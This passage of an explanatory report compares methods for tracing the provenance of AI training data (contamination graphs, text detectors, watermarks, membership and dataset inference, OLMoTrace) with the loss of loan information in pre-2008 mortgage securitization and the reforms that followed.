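|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-Preview | Omni-MATH | 3,502 | 79.48% |
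| Big-Math-RL-Verified | Omni-MATH | 2,554 | 57.97% |
| Caco-1.3M | The two datasets above | 1,672 | 37.95% |

Training on Caco-1.3M may therefore expose a model to more than a third of the test. Reading a sample of the data would probably not reveal this. If each leaked problem appears once, the leaked problems make up 0.13 percent of the 1.3 million examples, and a random sample of 500 would contain fewer than one on average. A developer can use the graph to identify which benchmark to search for.

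A path in the graph only shows how test questions could have got in, so Li and colleagues searched for exact matches to check whether they did. They trace a path from Omni-MATH to another dataset, LIMO, but give no count of leaked problems for it.

Contamination can also distort comparisons between datasets. *OpenDataArena* (2025), from the same laboratory, describes a public ranking of more than 120 datasets, made by training the same base models on each dataset separately and testing the results on 22 benchmarks. With one base model, a dataset called AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled came first in mathematics and third in code, which *OpenDataArena* attributes to the breadth and diversity of its sources. According to *Tracing the Roots*, the dataset also contains 29 percent of Omni-MATH and 45 percent of a version of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, both of which the ranking uses as tests.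 Omni-MATH is one of nine mathematics tests, so it can account for at most 11 points of the dataset's average gain of 37.7, but even a few points could change which dataset comes first.

#### Sampling from the oldest datasets

Li and colleagues also used the graph to build a more varied dataset. From the 212 datasets with no recorded parents, they chose 31 that other developers had reused and that suited post-training. After removing duplicates, they had 570,000 instructions. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is 1 if all examples are identical and equals the number of examples if they have nothing in common.

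Their selection scored 452, compared with 438 for OpenHermes-2.5, which is slightly larger, and 133 for OpenThoughts3, which is about twice as large. Removing near-copies probably accounts for part of the advantage. The researchers didn't train a model on the selection, so we don't know whether the extra variety helps.

#### Undocumented parents

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover a source that a dataset's makers forgot to mention or chose to hide. A dataset with undocumented parents looks the same in the graph as one written from scratch. One of the 31 supposedly original datasets is called openr1_hard, which suggests that its makers selected it from OpenR1, which is also in the graph.

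The graph also contains only datasets, so it misses test questions that reach a student model through a teacher model's answers. A path in the graph is therefore a good reason to check for contamination, but the lack of one doesn't rule contamination out. The paper doesn't test the graph against datasets whose parents are already known, so the graph's error rate is unclear.

### Detecting model-written text

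Without documentation, a developer can run a detector on the text to score how likely it is that a model wrote it. Some detectors measure perplexity, which tends to be low for model-written text because generators favour likely words. Others are classifiers trained on human and model writing. Neither kind can identify the seed or the prompt.

There is no single error rate for detectors, because it depends on the detector, the generator and the kind of text. Even a good detector can be wrong about half of the texts it flags if synthetic text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of synthetic texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. If 100 texts out of 1,000 are synthetic, it correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 9 human texts, so 91 percent of its flags are right. If only 10 are synthetic, it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags about 10, and only 48 percent are right.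 For a synthetic share $p$, the proportion of correct flags is

$$\frac{0.9p}{0.9p+0.01(1-p)}.$$

| Synthetic share of the pool | Flags that are right | Synthetic share of unflagged texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 97% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 99% | 9.2% |

With older text, the main danger is deleting human writing. With recent text, it is the synthetic documents that the detector misses.

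#### How much of the web is synthetic

Estimates of how much of the web is AI-generated range from a tenth to a half, partly because researchers count different things. Drawing on more than 5 million pages, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that nearly 25 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated text by August 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that the Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on about 10 percent of 10,000 random pages from July 2026. Some of the gap may come from the choice of detector and from whether a page with a little AI text counts. Language doesn't explain it, because Pew studied English pages and the larger study found more AI text in English than in other languages.

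The share is higher among new pages. Pew found 35 percent for pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to TechRadar's *The death of the human web*. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* describes a separate study that also found about 35 percent, for websites newly published by mid-2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a count by the firm Graphite that covered only English articles and lists. About half of the new ones have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025, and the share has stopped growing.

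A developer who has kept web addresses and crawl dates can use them to judge whether a page flagged as AI-generated really is. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found almost no AI text before 2022, and much less on .gov and .edu sites than on .com sites. A flag on a page crawled in 2019 is therefore almost certainly wrong, while one on an obscure commercial page from 2026 is probably right.

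Detectors are more useful for estimating the synthetic share of a whole pool than for judging single documents, because known errors can be subtracted. If the detector in the example flags a share $r$ of the pool, the true share is

$$p=\frac{r-0.01}{0.89}.$$

If a detector catches 90 percent of synthetic documents, wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written ones, and flags 10 percent of a pool, then about 10.1 percent of the pool is synthetic. If the false alarm rate is really 3 percent, the synthetic share is about 8 percent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* makes a more elaborate correction that uses several detectors and allows their accuracy to differ between groups of pages.

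#### Watermarks

A generator's developer can make its output easier to recognize by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. In one common design, the generator uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half before each token, then favours tokens from one half. Anyone with the key can count how many tokens come from the favoured half, which is about 50% in human text and higher in watermarked text.

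Suppose 140 tokens out of 200 come from the favoured half. That is 40 more than expected in human text, where the standard deviation is $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25}$, or 7.1. Fewer than one in ten million human texts would reach that count by chance. If someone then rewrites the text so that only half of the tokens still carry the pattern, the expected count falls to 120. About 3 in 1,000 human texts would reach that count by chance.

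A strong watermark is much better evidence than a detector's score, but a missing watermark proves little. Many generators don't add watermarks, and people who run a downloadable model themselves can leave them out.

### Testing a model for synthetic training data

Sometimes an outsider can't see the training data at all, only the model. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, tested whether an auditor can tell that a developer used synthetic data. Their method relies on the fact that classifiers trained on synthetic text tend to be more confident about synthetic text. To audit a spam filter, for example, the auditor takes these steps:

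1. Collect real emails and have a language model write synthetic ones.
2. Train 10 spam filters on real emails and 10 on synthetic emails or a mixture.
3. Give each filter 200 synthetic emails and record its average confidence in the correct answer.
4. Find the confidence level that best separates the two groups.
5. Give the same emails to the filter under audit and see which side of that level it falls on.

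Across three tasks, the auditor's test of classifiers was right 86.8 percent of the time. Training the 20 reference classifiers cost less than two dollars per task. With access to the classifier's parameters and more reference models, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent. For models that write summaries, the auditor instead compares their output with human summaries, and the best version of this test was right 88.0 percent of the time.

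Half of the audited classifiers in these tests had trained on synthetic data, so the base-rate problem applies here too. If the method has equal false-positive and false-negative rates and only a tenth of classifiers have trained on synthetic data, 42 percent of its positive results will be correct.

The method also needs reference models that have never seen synthetic text. Wu and colleagues used small language models such as BERT, whose original training data, they argue, is too old to contain much synthetic text. They didn't test large language models because that would have required training reference models from scratch. Doing so today would also require a large collection of text known to be human-written, which is hard to assemble without records.

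A positive result is evidence that some of the training data was synthetic. In one experiment, the researchers also identified which of four generators had produced it, with 94.5 percent accuracy. The method can't identify the individual documents or their seeds.

### Testing whether a model trained on a dataset

An author may want to know whether a developer trained a model on a particular text. Membership inference estimates this from the probabilities the model gives the text's tokens, which tend to be higher for text it trained on. Simple, repetitive text also gets high probabilities, so one method compares the model's probabilities with how much a file compressor can shrink the text.

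Tests on a single text give only weak evidence of whether a model was trained on it. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. It compared texts from the training data with outside texts matched for wording and, where possible, quality and date. Given one text of each kind, the best methods scored the training text higher 68 percent of the time on average (an AUC of 0.68), compared with 50 percent for guessing. With unmatched texts, the AUC shifted by up to 0.42.

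#### Dataset inference

Dataset inference combines these weak signals across many texts. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) gives the example of a writer who suspects a developer trained a model on their books. A trusted third party obtains the model's token probabilities for the books and compares them with those for similar texts that the model can't have trained on.

1. Score all the texts with several membership tests.
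2. Use some of the texts to learn how best to combine the scores.
3. Use the rest to test whether the books score higher on average than the unseen texts, by more than chance would explain.

Combining scores from many texts makes it much easier to tell training texts from unseen ones. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.68 means the average training text scores 0.66 standard deviations higher than the average unseen text. With 100 independent texts in each group, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2/100}$, or 0.14 standard deviations. The gap is then 4.7 standard errors, which is very unlikely to occur by chance.

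But any other difference between the groups also becomes easier to detect. Suppose the model never trained on the books, but their style raises their scores by 0.1 standard deviations. With 1,000 texts in each group, that is a gap of 2.2 standard errors, which is large enough under the usual test to wrongly conclude that the model trained on them. Adding more texts makes this false alarm more likely.

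Suitable comparison texts are rare. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found measurable differences even between a single blogger's posts used for training and those held out at random. It proposes generating the comparison texts with a model, but notes that these may also differ from natural text.

#### How often the verdicts are right

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, checked dataset inference, the version with generated comparison texts, and a third method called CoDeC. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct, or 60 percent. (They counted inconclusive results as failures, which makes CoDeC look somewhat worse.)

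Ordinary dataset inference did well under favourable conditions, giving 28 correct verdicts out of 32 on models trained on the Pile, a well-documented collection. On OLMo 2, it gave 12 correct verdicts out of 18. It correctly detected that the model had trained on the training questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, but wrongly indicated that the model had also trained on those of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the test questions they used for comparison may differ from the training questions in difficulty or style.

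Generated comparison texts worked poorly for small datasets. With 2,000 texts per set, a classifier could easily tell real text from generated text, and only 12 of 32 verdicts were correct. When the generators were trained on far more text, 23 were correct. CoDeC tests whether showing a model other examples from a dataset improves its predictions. It gave nearly the same scores to data that models had trained on and similar data that they had not trained on.

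With a truly comparable set of unseen texts, a positive result is good evidence that the model trained on at least part of the dataset, or on copies of it. It doesn't show which documents the model trained on, or whether the developer got them from the author's site, a mirror or another dataset. A negative result is weak evidence that the model didn't train on the dataset. Dataset inference missed the training questions of one medical benchmark in all seven medical models that Zarzecki and colleagues tested.

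### Searching the training data for a model's words

If the training data is available, an engineer can search it for passages that match a model's answer. Unlike DebugLM, this requires no special training of the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo 2's training data in about 4.5 seconds.

The developers first sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase without reading the whole collection. If the phrase isn't there, the longest match for its opening words must be next to where the phrase would have been, so one lookup is enough to find it.

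For each answer, the tool finds the longest word-for-word matches and keeps those made of the least common words, since a match on "at the end of the" is little evidence of where an answer came from. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. A user checking a claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can open the matching pages and usually see their web addresses.

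Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer or supports it. Hundreds of pages may contain the same sentence, and the model might still have produced it if any one of them had been missing. The writer may also have quoted a claim in order to reject it.

The tool misses sources that say the same thing in different words. If a model gives the instruction "Process the jars in boiling water for 20 minutes", a search will find the bean tutorial but not the forum post it came from, which says "20 min in boiling water". The same problem occurs with code. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming variables breaks up the matches, and OLMoTrace then does much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens.

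Other methods look for documents that support an answer even if the wording differs. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested several of these methods on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, so they knew which article contained each fact. The best ordinary search method put the right article among its top ten results 35.0 percent of the time on average. A ranking model trained for the task raised this to 52.2 percent.

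### What each method can recover

| Method | Access needed | Typical error | What stays unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documentation | Papers, READMEs and web pages | Misses unreported parents | Hidden sources, links that run through models |
| Detector | The text | With the example detector, 9% of flags are wrong if a tenth of texts are synthetic, and 52% if one in a hundred is | Seed, prompt |
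| Watermark | The text and the secret key | Misses unmarked or heavily rewritten text | Seed, prompt |
| Synthetic artifact auditing | The model's outputs, and reference models | About 13% of verdicts on small classifiers | Which documents were synthetic, and their seeds |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities | Ranks a matched pair wrongly 32% of the time | How the text reached the developer |
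| Dataset inference | Token probabilities and comparable unseen texts | False alarms when the two sets differ, 6 wrong verdicts out of 18 on OLMo 2 | Which documents the developer used, and where they came from |
| OLMoTrace | The full training data | Misses reworded sources, finds coincidental matches | Which document caused the answer |

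## How pooling mortgages hid the quality of loans

Securitization means pooling loans and selling claims on the borrowers' payments to investors. US lenders securitized millions of mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, and economists have since compared what investors knew about the loans with how the loans performed. Like training documents, these mortgages changed hands several times, and some of the information about their history was lost.

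Securitization was especially common in subprime lending (lending to people with weak credit). Lenders securitized almost 80 percent of subprime mortgages, according to *Turning a Blind Eye* (Engel and McCoy, 2007).

### From borrower to investor

A typical subprime loan went through these steps:

1. A borrower applied to a lender, often through a broker, and an appraiser estimated what the house was worth.
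2. The lender made the loan and sold it to an investment bank, which put it into a trust with many others.
3. The bank divided the trust's income into tranches, classes of claims with different places in the order of repayment. Losses hit the lowest tranche first. A rating agency graded each tranche, and most of the money was in tranches with the top grade, AAA.
4. Pension funds, insurers and other investors bought the tranches.
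5. Other firms bought low-rated tranches from many trusts, pooled them and divided the new pool into tranches. These products are called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. Rating agencies gave most of them AAA grades too, and some CDOs pooled the tranches of other CDOs.

Each party had different facts about the loan:

| Party | Facts it had or could get |
|---|---|
| Lender or broker | Application, documents, impressions of the borrower, any second mortgage it had made |
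| Investment bank | Loan file, a row of data on each loan, results of checks on a sample |
| Rating agency | Data such as credit scores and locations |
| Investor in a trust | Prospectus, ratings, data on each loan |
| Investor in a CDO | Ratings of the pooled tranches, and loan data only by going through every underlying trust |

Investors in an ordinary trust could therefore see more than averages. But the data had no columns for some facts, some columns contained false entries, and the bank did not share the results of its checks.

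Sometimes even the bank lacked basic facts about the loans. Engel and McCoy quote a 2004 prospectus for a pool in which about 21 percent of the loans met one named firm's lending criteria. The criteria for the rest were "generally not available" because many of the loans came from brokers and other middlemen who couldn't say in detail how the original lenders had approved them.

### Why sellers pool

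DeMarzo (1997), in *The Pooling and Tranching of Securities*, models a seller who knows more than the buyers. An asset eventually pays

$$Y = X + Z.$$

Here $X$ is the payment the seller expects, given everything it knows about the asset. Buyers don't know $X$. The other part, $Z$, is risk that the seller can't predict either, and its average is zero.

The seller wants cash now and values a dollar of future payments at only $\delta$, which is less than a dollar. Buyers value it at a full dollar, so both sides can gain from a sale. But buyers suspect that a seller who offers all of an asset has a bad one. A seller with a good asset can show its quality by keeping part of it and going without some of the cash. If the asset is worth $x$ and the lowest value buyers think possible is $x_0$, the share the seller offers is

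$$\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-1/(1-\delta)}.$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.9 and a bank has two loans, one worth $90,000 and the other worth $100,000. Buyers think each loan could be worth as little as $90,000.

| | Weaker loan alone | Better loan alone | Both loans as a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $90,000 | $100,000 | $190,000 |
| Share sold | 100% | 35% | 58% |
| Cash raised | $90,000 | $34,900 | $110,700 |
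| Bank's gain | $9,000 | $3,500 | $11,100 |

The bank gains 10 cents on every dollar of value it sells, so it makes $12,500 from separate sales and $11,100 from the pool. It makes less from the pool because it can no longer sell all of the weaker loan and little of the better one, which DeMarzo calls the information destruction effect. When the bank sells the loans separately, buyers can also work out what each one is worth from the share it offers. From the pool, they can learn only that the total is $190,000, which would also be the total if each loan were worth $95,000.

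#### Tranching

Pooling can still benefit the bank if it also creates tranches. In a large pool, the unpredictable parts of the payments mostly cancel out if they are independent. The bank can then sell a senior claim on roughly the lowest total that buyers think possible, which will almost always be paid in full. Buyers hardly need to know $X$ to price this claim, so the bank can sell all of it.

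If half the loans in a large pool are worth $90,000 and half are worth $100,000, the bank gains about $6,200 per loan by selling the loans separately and $5,500 by selling plain shares in the pool. If it sells a senior claim on the pool instead, the gain approaches $9,000 per loan.

The senior claim is safe only if the loans don't all fail together. For example, two loans might each have a 90 percent chance of repaying $100,000 and otherwise pay nothing. A senior claim collects the first $100,000 and a junior claim collects the rest. If the loans fail independently, the senior claim fails 1 percent of the time and the junior claim 19 percent.

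Now suppose a CDO manager buys the junior claims from two such pools and sells a new senior claim on them. If two assets each fail with probability $p$, and their failures have correlation $\rho$, both fail with probability

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

| Correlation between the two assets | Failure of a senior claim on two loans | Failure of a senior claim on two junior claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3.6% |
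| 0.01 | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 19.0% |

*Ten Years of Evidence*, Griffin's (2020) review of research on the crisis, reports that rating agencies' CDO models assumed an average default correlation of about 0.01 between the tranches in a pool. Under that assumption, re-pooling appears to turn claims that fail 19 percent of the time into one that fails less than 4 percent of the time. When house prices fall nationwide, loans in every pool fail together, so the lower rows are more realistic.

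#### Sellers who know little

A seller who can't tell good loans from bad ones has a different reason to pool them. Suppose a lender has two loans, one worth $60,000 and the other worth $140,000, but doesn't know which is which. Ordinary investors don't know either, but an investment bank does, and it will pay up to 90 percent of a loan's value.

If the lender sells the loans separately and investors bid the average of $100,000 for each, the bank takes the better loan and leaves them with the one worth $60,000. Investors who expect this bid only $60,000 per loan, and the lender raises $120,000. If the lender sells both loans as one pool, the bank can't pick out the better one. The pool is worth $180,000 to the bank and $200,000 to ordinary investors, so they can safely bid $200,000.

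DeMarzo combines these results into a sequence in which lenders who know little about their loans pool them, and better-informed banks buy the best pools, pool them again and sell senior tranches. Nobody in the model lies or breaks a rule, but investors end up knowing little about the individual loans behind their claims.

### Facts that lenders stopped collecting

In DeMarzo's model, the seller already has its information. A real lender has to spend time and money to learn about a borrower, and it has less reason to do so if it will soon sell the loan. Economists use the term "hard information" for facts that a buyer can verify, such as a credit score. "Soft information" is difficult to document or verify, such as a loan officer's impression that an applicant may soon lose their job.

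In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) looked for the effect of easier resale by comparing borrowers just above and just below a credit score of 620. Two large government-sponsored mortgage buyers had warned lenders against lending below that score, and private investors followed the same rule of thumb. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 carry almost the same risk, but lenders could sell the 621 loan more easily.

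The sample contained more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave limited proof of income or assets, lenders securitized more than twice as many with credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 had a two-year default rate about 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than those just below, even though they should have been slightly safer. The average default rate was 5 percent.

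For loans with full documentation, the equivalent cut-off was 600. Lenders again securitized about twice as many loans above the cut-off, but Keys and colleagues found no significant difference in defaults. This supports their explanation, since full documentation leaves a loan officer less to find out in other ways. They also studied New Jersey and Georgia, where new lending laws temporarily made resale harder. The jump in defaults at 620 shrank while the states strictly enforced the laws and returned after the states repealed them.

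Bubb and Kaufman (2011) accept that lenders' behaviour changed at 620, but argue that the evidence doesn't fit the idea that easier securitization caused the change. Keys and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this criticism that it wrongly combined loans sold to private buyers with loans sold to government-sponsored ones. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012), a follow-up that also covered loans banks had kept, again found an effect for low-documentation subprime loans. The change was in lenders' decisions based on facts they didn't report to investors. The meaning of the 620 line is still disputed, but the follow-up doesn't rely on it alone.

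#### Why default models failed

Less screening also undermines any model that predicts defaults from the remaining facts. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and 10 of them would default. A careful lender interviews them all and turns away six of the 10 who would default. Of the 94 loans it makes, four default, or 4.3 percent. A model fitted to these loans will predict 4.3 percent for that score. If the lender then stops interviewing and accepts everyone, the default rate rises to 10 percent, even though every credit score is correct and the model's inputs are unchanged.

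*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) found this pattern in securitized subprime loans from 1997 to 2006. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the size of the loan relative to the house's value) explained 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006. Lenders apparently came to set rates mostly by facts they could pass on to the loan's buyer.

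The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized fewer loans, and used it to predict defaults on later ones. The model predicted too few defaults, and its errors grew as securitization increased. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, where soft information is most valuable, and smaller for loans with full documentation. As a check, the researchers fitted a model to loans from part of the early period and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, where its errors averaged about zero.

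Falling house prices explain only part of the failure. The model already predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model as new data came in and included later changes in house prices, about half of the error remained.

### False entries and checks that stayed private

Suppose a family buys a $200,000 house with a first mortgage of $160,000 and a second of $40,000, borrowing the whole price. If the data that investors see leaves out the second mortgage, the family seems to have put in 20 percent of its own money, and the loan looks much safer than it is.

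In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) compared the data given to investors with a credit bureau's records on the same loans. Of the loans reported as having no second mortgage, more than 7 percent had one, or 13.6 percent by a broader definition. For these loans, the reported figures understated total borrowing by an average of about 20 percent of the house's value. The misreported loans were about 10 percentage points (about 70 percent) more likely to default than similar loans without a second mortgage.

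Errors in matching the two sets of records could produce false alarms. To check for this, Piskorski and colleagues looked at the few loans whose balances differed between the two sources, probably because of data errors. Those loans defaulted no more than usual, so matching errors are unlikely to explain the result.

One large subprime lender's internal database listed the second mortgage in almost all the misreported cases, so the correct information was lost somewhere between the lender and the investors. Other false entries, which listed investment properties as the borrower's own home, seem to have arisen earlier, with the borrower or broker.

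Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, checked loans for inflated appraisals, hidden second mortgages, and false claims about who lived in the house. About 48 percent of the loans had at least one of these problems, and the borrowers on those loans were 51 percent more likely to fall behind on payments.

#### Clayton's reports

Before buying loans, banks also paid outside firms to check them. Vicki Beal, a senior executive of one such firm, Clayton Holdings, described the process to the official inquiry into the crisis (*Testimony of Vicki Beal*, 2010). The client chose a sample, usually 10 to 20 percent of the pool. Clayton's reviewers compared each file with the lender's own rules and graded the loan. The client could waive a failing grade and accept the loan.

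Clients used the findings to negotiate better prices from lenders. The reports belonged to the clients, and Clayton did not know of any that reached investors or rating agencies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reviewed many prospectuses and found that they left this information out, according to a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread on FCIC Report* (2011).

The Huffington Post reported that Clayton flagged 28 percent of the loans it reviewed, and that clients accepted 39 percent of the flagged loans anyway. Suppose a bank had Clayton check 100 loans chosen at random from a pool of 1,000. Clayton would flag 28, and the bank would accept 11 of those and drop 17. About 252 of the 900 unchecked loans would also have been flagged if Clayton had reviewed them. The final pool would contain about 263 such loans out of 983, or 27 percent, only slightly below the original 28 percent.

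A flag didn't always mean a loan was bad. Beal gave examples ranging from a missing appraisal to a credit score of 640 where the minimum was 650. Some clients also picked loans they were already worried about, in which case the unchecked loans would be better than assumed here. But Clayton didn't confirm that the documents in a file were genuine, so a loan with a forged payslip could pass.

### How much of the loss did bad information cause?

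Paul Willen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, and his coauthors Chris Foote and Kris Gerardi argued that false loan data had little to do with the financial crisis. Their 2013 article in Real Estate Research, *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis*, was a response to an early draft of the study by Piskorski and colleagues.

In August 2005, the investment bank Lehman Brothers forecast that subprime pools would lose 17.1 percent if house prices fell by 5 percent a year for three years. Prices fell about twice as fast, and by 2013 the expected loss on those pools was about 23 percent. Lehman's analysts had judged the loans quite well, but they had thought a large fall in prices was unlikely.

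Willen gives two reasons why false data needn't spoil such a forecast. Investors know that sellers may lie, so they assume some of the data is wrong. They also predict defaults from how earlier loans with the same description performed. If 7 percent of homes labeled "owner-occupied" have always been investment properties, the past default rate already reflects the mislabeling.

Even for an investor who believed everything, the effect is small. The largest figures in the draft were that 15 percent of home-purchase loans had some false entry and that these loans were 1.6 times as likely to default. Actual defaults would then exceed the forecast by a factor of

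$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 1.6 = 1.09.$$

Accounting for false entries would raise a forecast default rate of 8 percent to 8.72 percent. The default rate on subprime loans from 2006 was about 40 percentage points higher than expected, so false entries would explain 0.72 of those 40 points.

Later estimates of misreporting don't overturn this result:

| Source of the estimate | Loans with false entries | Relative default rate | An 8% forecast becomes |
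|---|---|---|---|
| Willen, from the 2013 draft | 15% | 1.6 | 8.7% |
| Piskorski and colleagues, published version | 14% | 1.7 | 8.8% |
| Griffin and Maturana | 48% | 1.51 | 10.0% |

Even in the last row, false entries explain only 2 of the 40 points. But the calculation counts only the extra defaults that false entries would cause in normal times. Suppose instead that an investor had foreseen the fall in house prices and still believed the loan data. If actual defaults were 48 percent and the same ratios held in the crash, this investor would have forecast 44 percent using Willen's factor, or 39 percent using Griffin and Maturana's figures. False entries would then account for 4 to 9 points, which is still much less than half of the surprise.

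Piskorski and colleagues reply in their published study that pools with false entries did not sell at a discount. They had no sale prices, so they used stand-ins such as the pools' average interest rates. Their result suggests that investors couldn't tell which pools were worse. It doesn't refute Willen's claim that investors were suspicious of all pools, because a discount applied equally to every pool wouldn't show up in a comparison between them.

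Willen's second reason is weaker because past records are a good guide only if lenders keep choosing borrowers in the same way, and Rajan and colleagues found that they didn't. Griffin also questions whether house prices were a separate cause. Prices fell by 32.5 percent in postcode areas with a lot of misreporting, compared with 5.4 percent where there was little, perhaps because loans to people who couldn't afford them had pushed prices up first. Griffin acknowledges that most of the studies can't firmly establish cause, and discloses owning a company that is a party to mortgage-fraud lawsuits against banks.

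Losses on the top-rated tranches were smaller than their reputation suggests. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) found that AAA tranches of privately securitized mortgages had lost an average of 2.3 percent by the end of 2013. Market prices fell much further because they reflected fear and forced sales as well as missed payments. An index of AAA subprime tranches from 2007 dropped by 75 percent, according to Griffin. BBB tranches from 2006 and 2007, which most AAA-rated CDOs were built from, lost more than 90 percent of their initial price and never recovered. The first round of tranching protected senior investors fairly well, but the CDOs relied on a second round, using tranches that turned out to fail together.

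Willen is probably right that false entries caused only a small part of the total loss. But investors can forecast the average loss well without knowing which pools or loans are bad.

### How far the comparison with training data holds

The buyer of a dataset can be as far from the original documents as a CDO investor was from a borrower. For example, olympiad test problems entered Caco-1.3M through two other datasets. A supplier who bought text from several middlemen may be no better at explaining where it came from than the brokers in the 2004 prospectus were at explaining their loans.

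Quality classifiers can go out of date just as default models can, because a high score is weaker evidence of accuracy once generators rewrite carelessly written pages. A developer could test for this with Rajan and colleagues' method, comparing how well quality scores predict factual errors on pages from before 2022 and on newer ones. The test is possible only if the pipeline has kept the crawl dates.

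A shared generator can put the same error in many datasets, much as a fall in house prices can make many mortgages default together. Suppose a developer combines ten datasets, each with a 5 percent chance of containing the same wrong canning time for green beans. If the errors are independent, the chance that most of the datasets contain it is about 3 in a million. If one generator produced all ten, that chance can reach 5 percent. Datasets from the same generator may have different names and publishers, so the developer needs lineage records to tell whether they share a source.

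Unlike a loan, data can be copied. In DeMarzo's model, a bank shows that a loan is good by keeping part of it, which leaves the bank with less cash. The seller of a dataset can deliver a complete copy and keep another, so keeping the data is no evidence of its quality. Copying also helps preserve information, because an archive may still hold the original page after every later version has lost its address. An archive can't recover a loan officer's impression of a borrower in 2005 if the officer never wrote it down.

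An investor with a share of a whole pool also needs less detail than a developer does. The investor receives a fraction of the total payments, so it doesn't matter which loans fail. A developer may drop some documents and repeat others several times, and can't use an overall figure for the dataset to decide which.

Bad documents are harder to identify afterwards than bad loans. Borrowers miss payments on known dates, and the studies by Keys, Rajan and Piskorski all depend on those defaults. No comparable event happens to a document, so a developer would have to train models with and without it to measure the harm it does. The effect of one document would usually be too small to detect. Training documents also have no market price, as traded tranches do, so other buyers can't learn of a problem from a sudden drop in price.

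Developers have a large advantage over mortgage investors because they can inspect everything they buy. Clayton's clients usually paid for a review of no more than a fifth of the loans, while a developer can run a classifier over every document. But reading more files would not necessarily have revealed the hidden second mortgages. Piskorski and colleagues found them by matching the loans to a credit bureau's separate records. A developer can similarly compare a dataset with the original crawl archive, which is much easier if each document still has its address and crawl date.

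## What loan-level disclosure rules changed

After the crisis, US and European authorities introduced four main reforms to securitization. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, introduced two of them, and the other two have both US and European versions.

| Repair | Problem it targets | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Loan-level disclosure | Investors lacked standard facts about each loan | Regulation AB II (US), the European Central Bank's reporting standards |
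| Risk retention | Sellers lost little when loans failed | Sellers generally keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk (US and EU) |
| Reports on repurchases | Investors couldn't see how often sellers bought back misdescribed loans | SEC Rule 15Ga-1 |
| Loan reviews | Banks kept reviewers' findings to themselves | SEC Rules 193 and 15Ga-2 |

### Keeping part of the risk

The way a seller keeps its 5 percent can determine whether it gains by checking loans. Suppose checking a loan carefully costs $200 and cuts the expected loss by $1,000. A seller who keeps 5 percent of every tranche saves only $50 per loan by checking, less than the $200 it spends. A seller who instead bears the pool's first losses, up to 5 percent of its value, saves the full $1,000 as long as losses stay under that limit.

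Compulsory retention is also a poor signal. In DeMarzo's model, a bank shows that a loan is good by choosing to keep part of it, but if every seller has to keep 5 percent, keeping that share reveals nothing about any one seller's loans. Buyers can still learn from what sellers do voluntarily. *Design of Financial Securities* (Begley and Purnanandam, 2017) studied 196 mortgage deals from before the crisis. Among deals with similar loans, those with a larger equity tranche (the lowest one) had fewer late payments. Buyers also paid more for the other tranches of those deals than for tranches with the same ratings in other deals.

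Klee and Shin (2020), in *Post-crisis Signals in Securitization*, found a similar signal in car loans. Lenders held their better loans longer before securitizing them, even when buyers couldn't see the difference in quality from the information they had. Investors paid more for these loans, which later performed better.

A dataset seller can keep a copy of everything it sells, so it needs a different signal, such as accepting part of the payment only after the buyer has checked the data.

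### Repurchases and loan reviews

Mortgage sellers had long promised to buy back loans that didn't match their description. The promise deters lying only if investors enforce it often enough. If a seller gains $2,000 by misdescribing a loan and would lose $60,000 by buying it back, the seller profits on average unless investors force a buyback in more than one case in 30. Rule 15Ga-1 makes sellers report the repurchase requests they receive and what became of them, so investors can compare one seller's record with another's.

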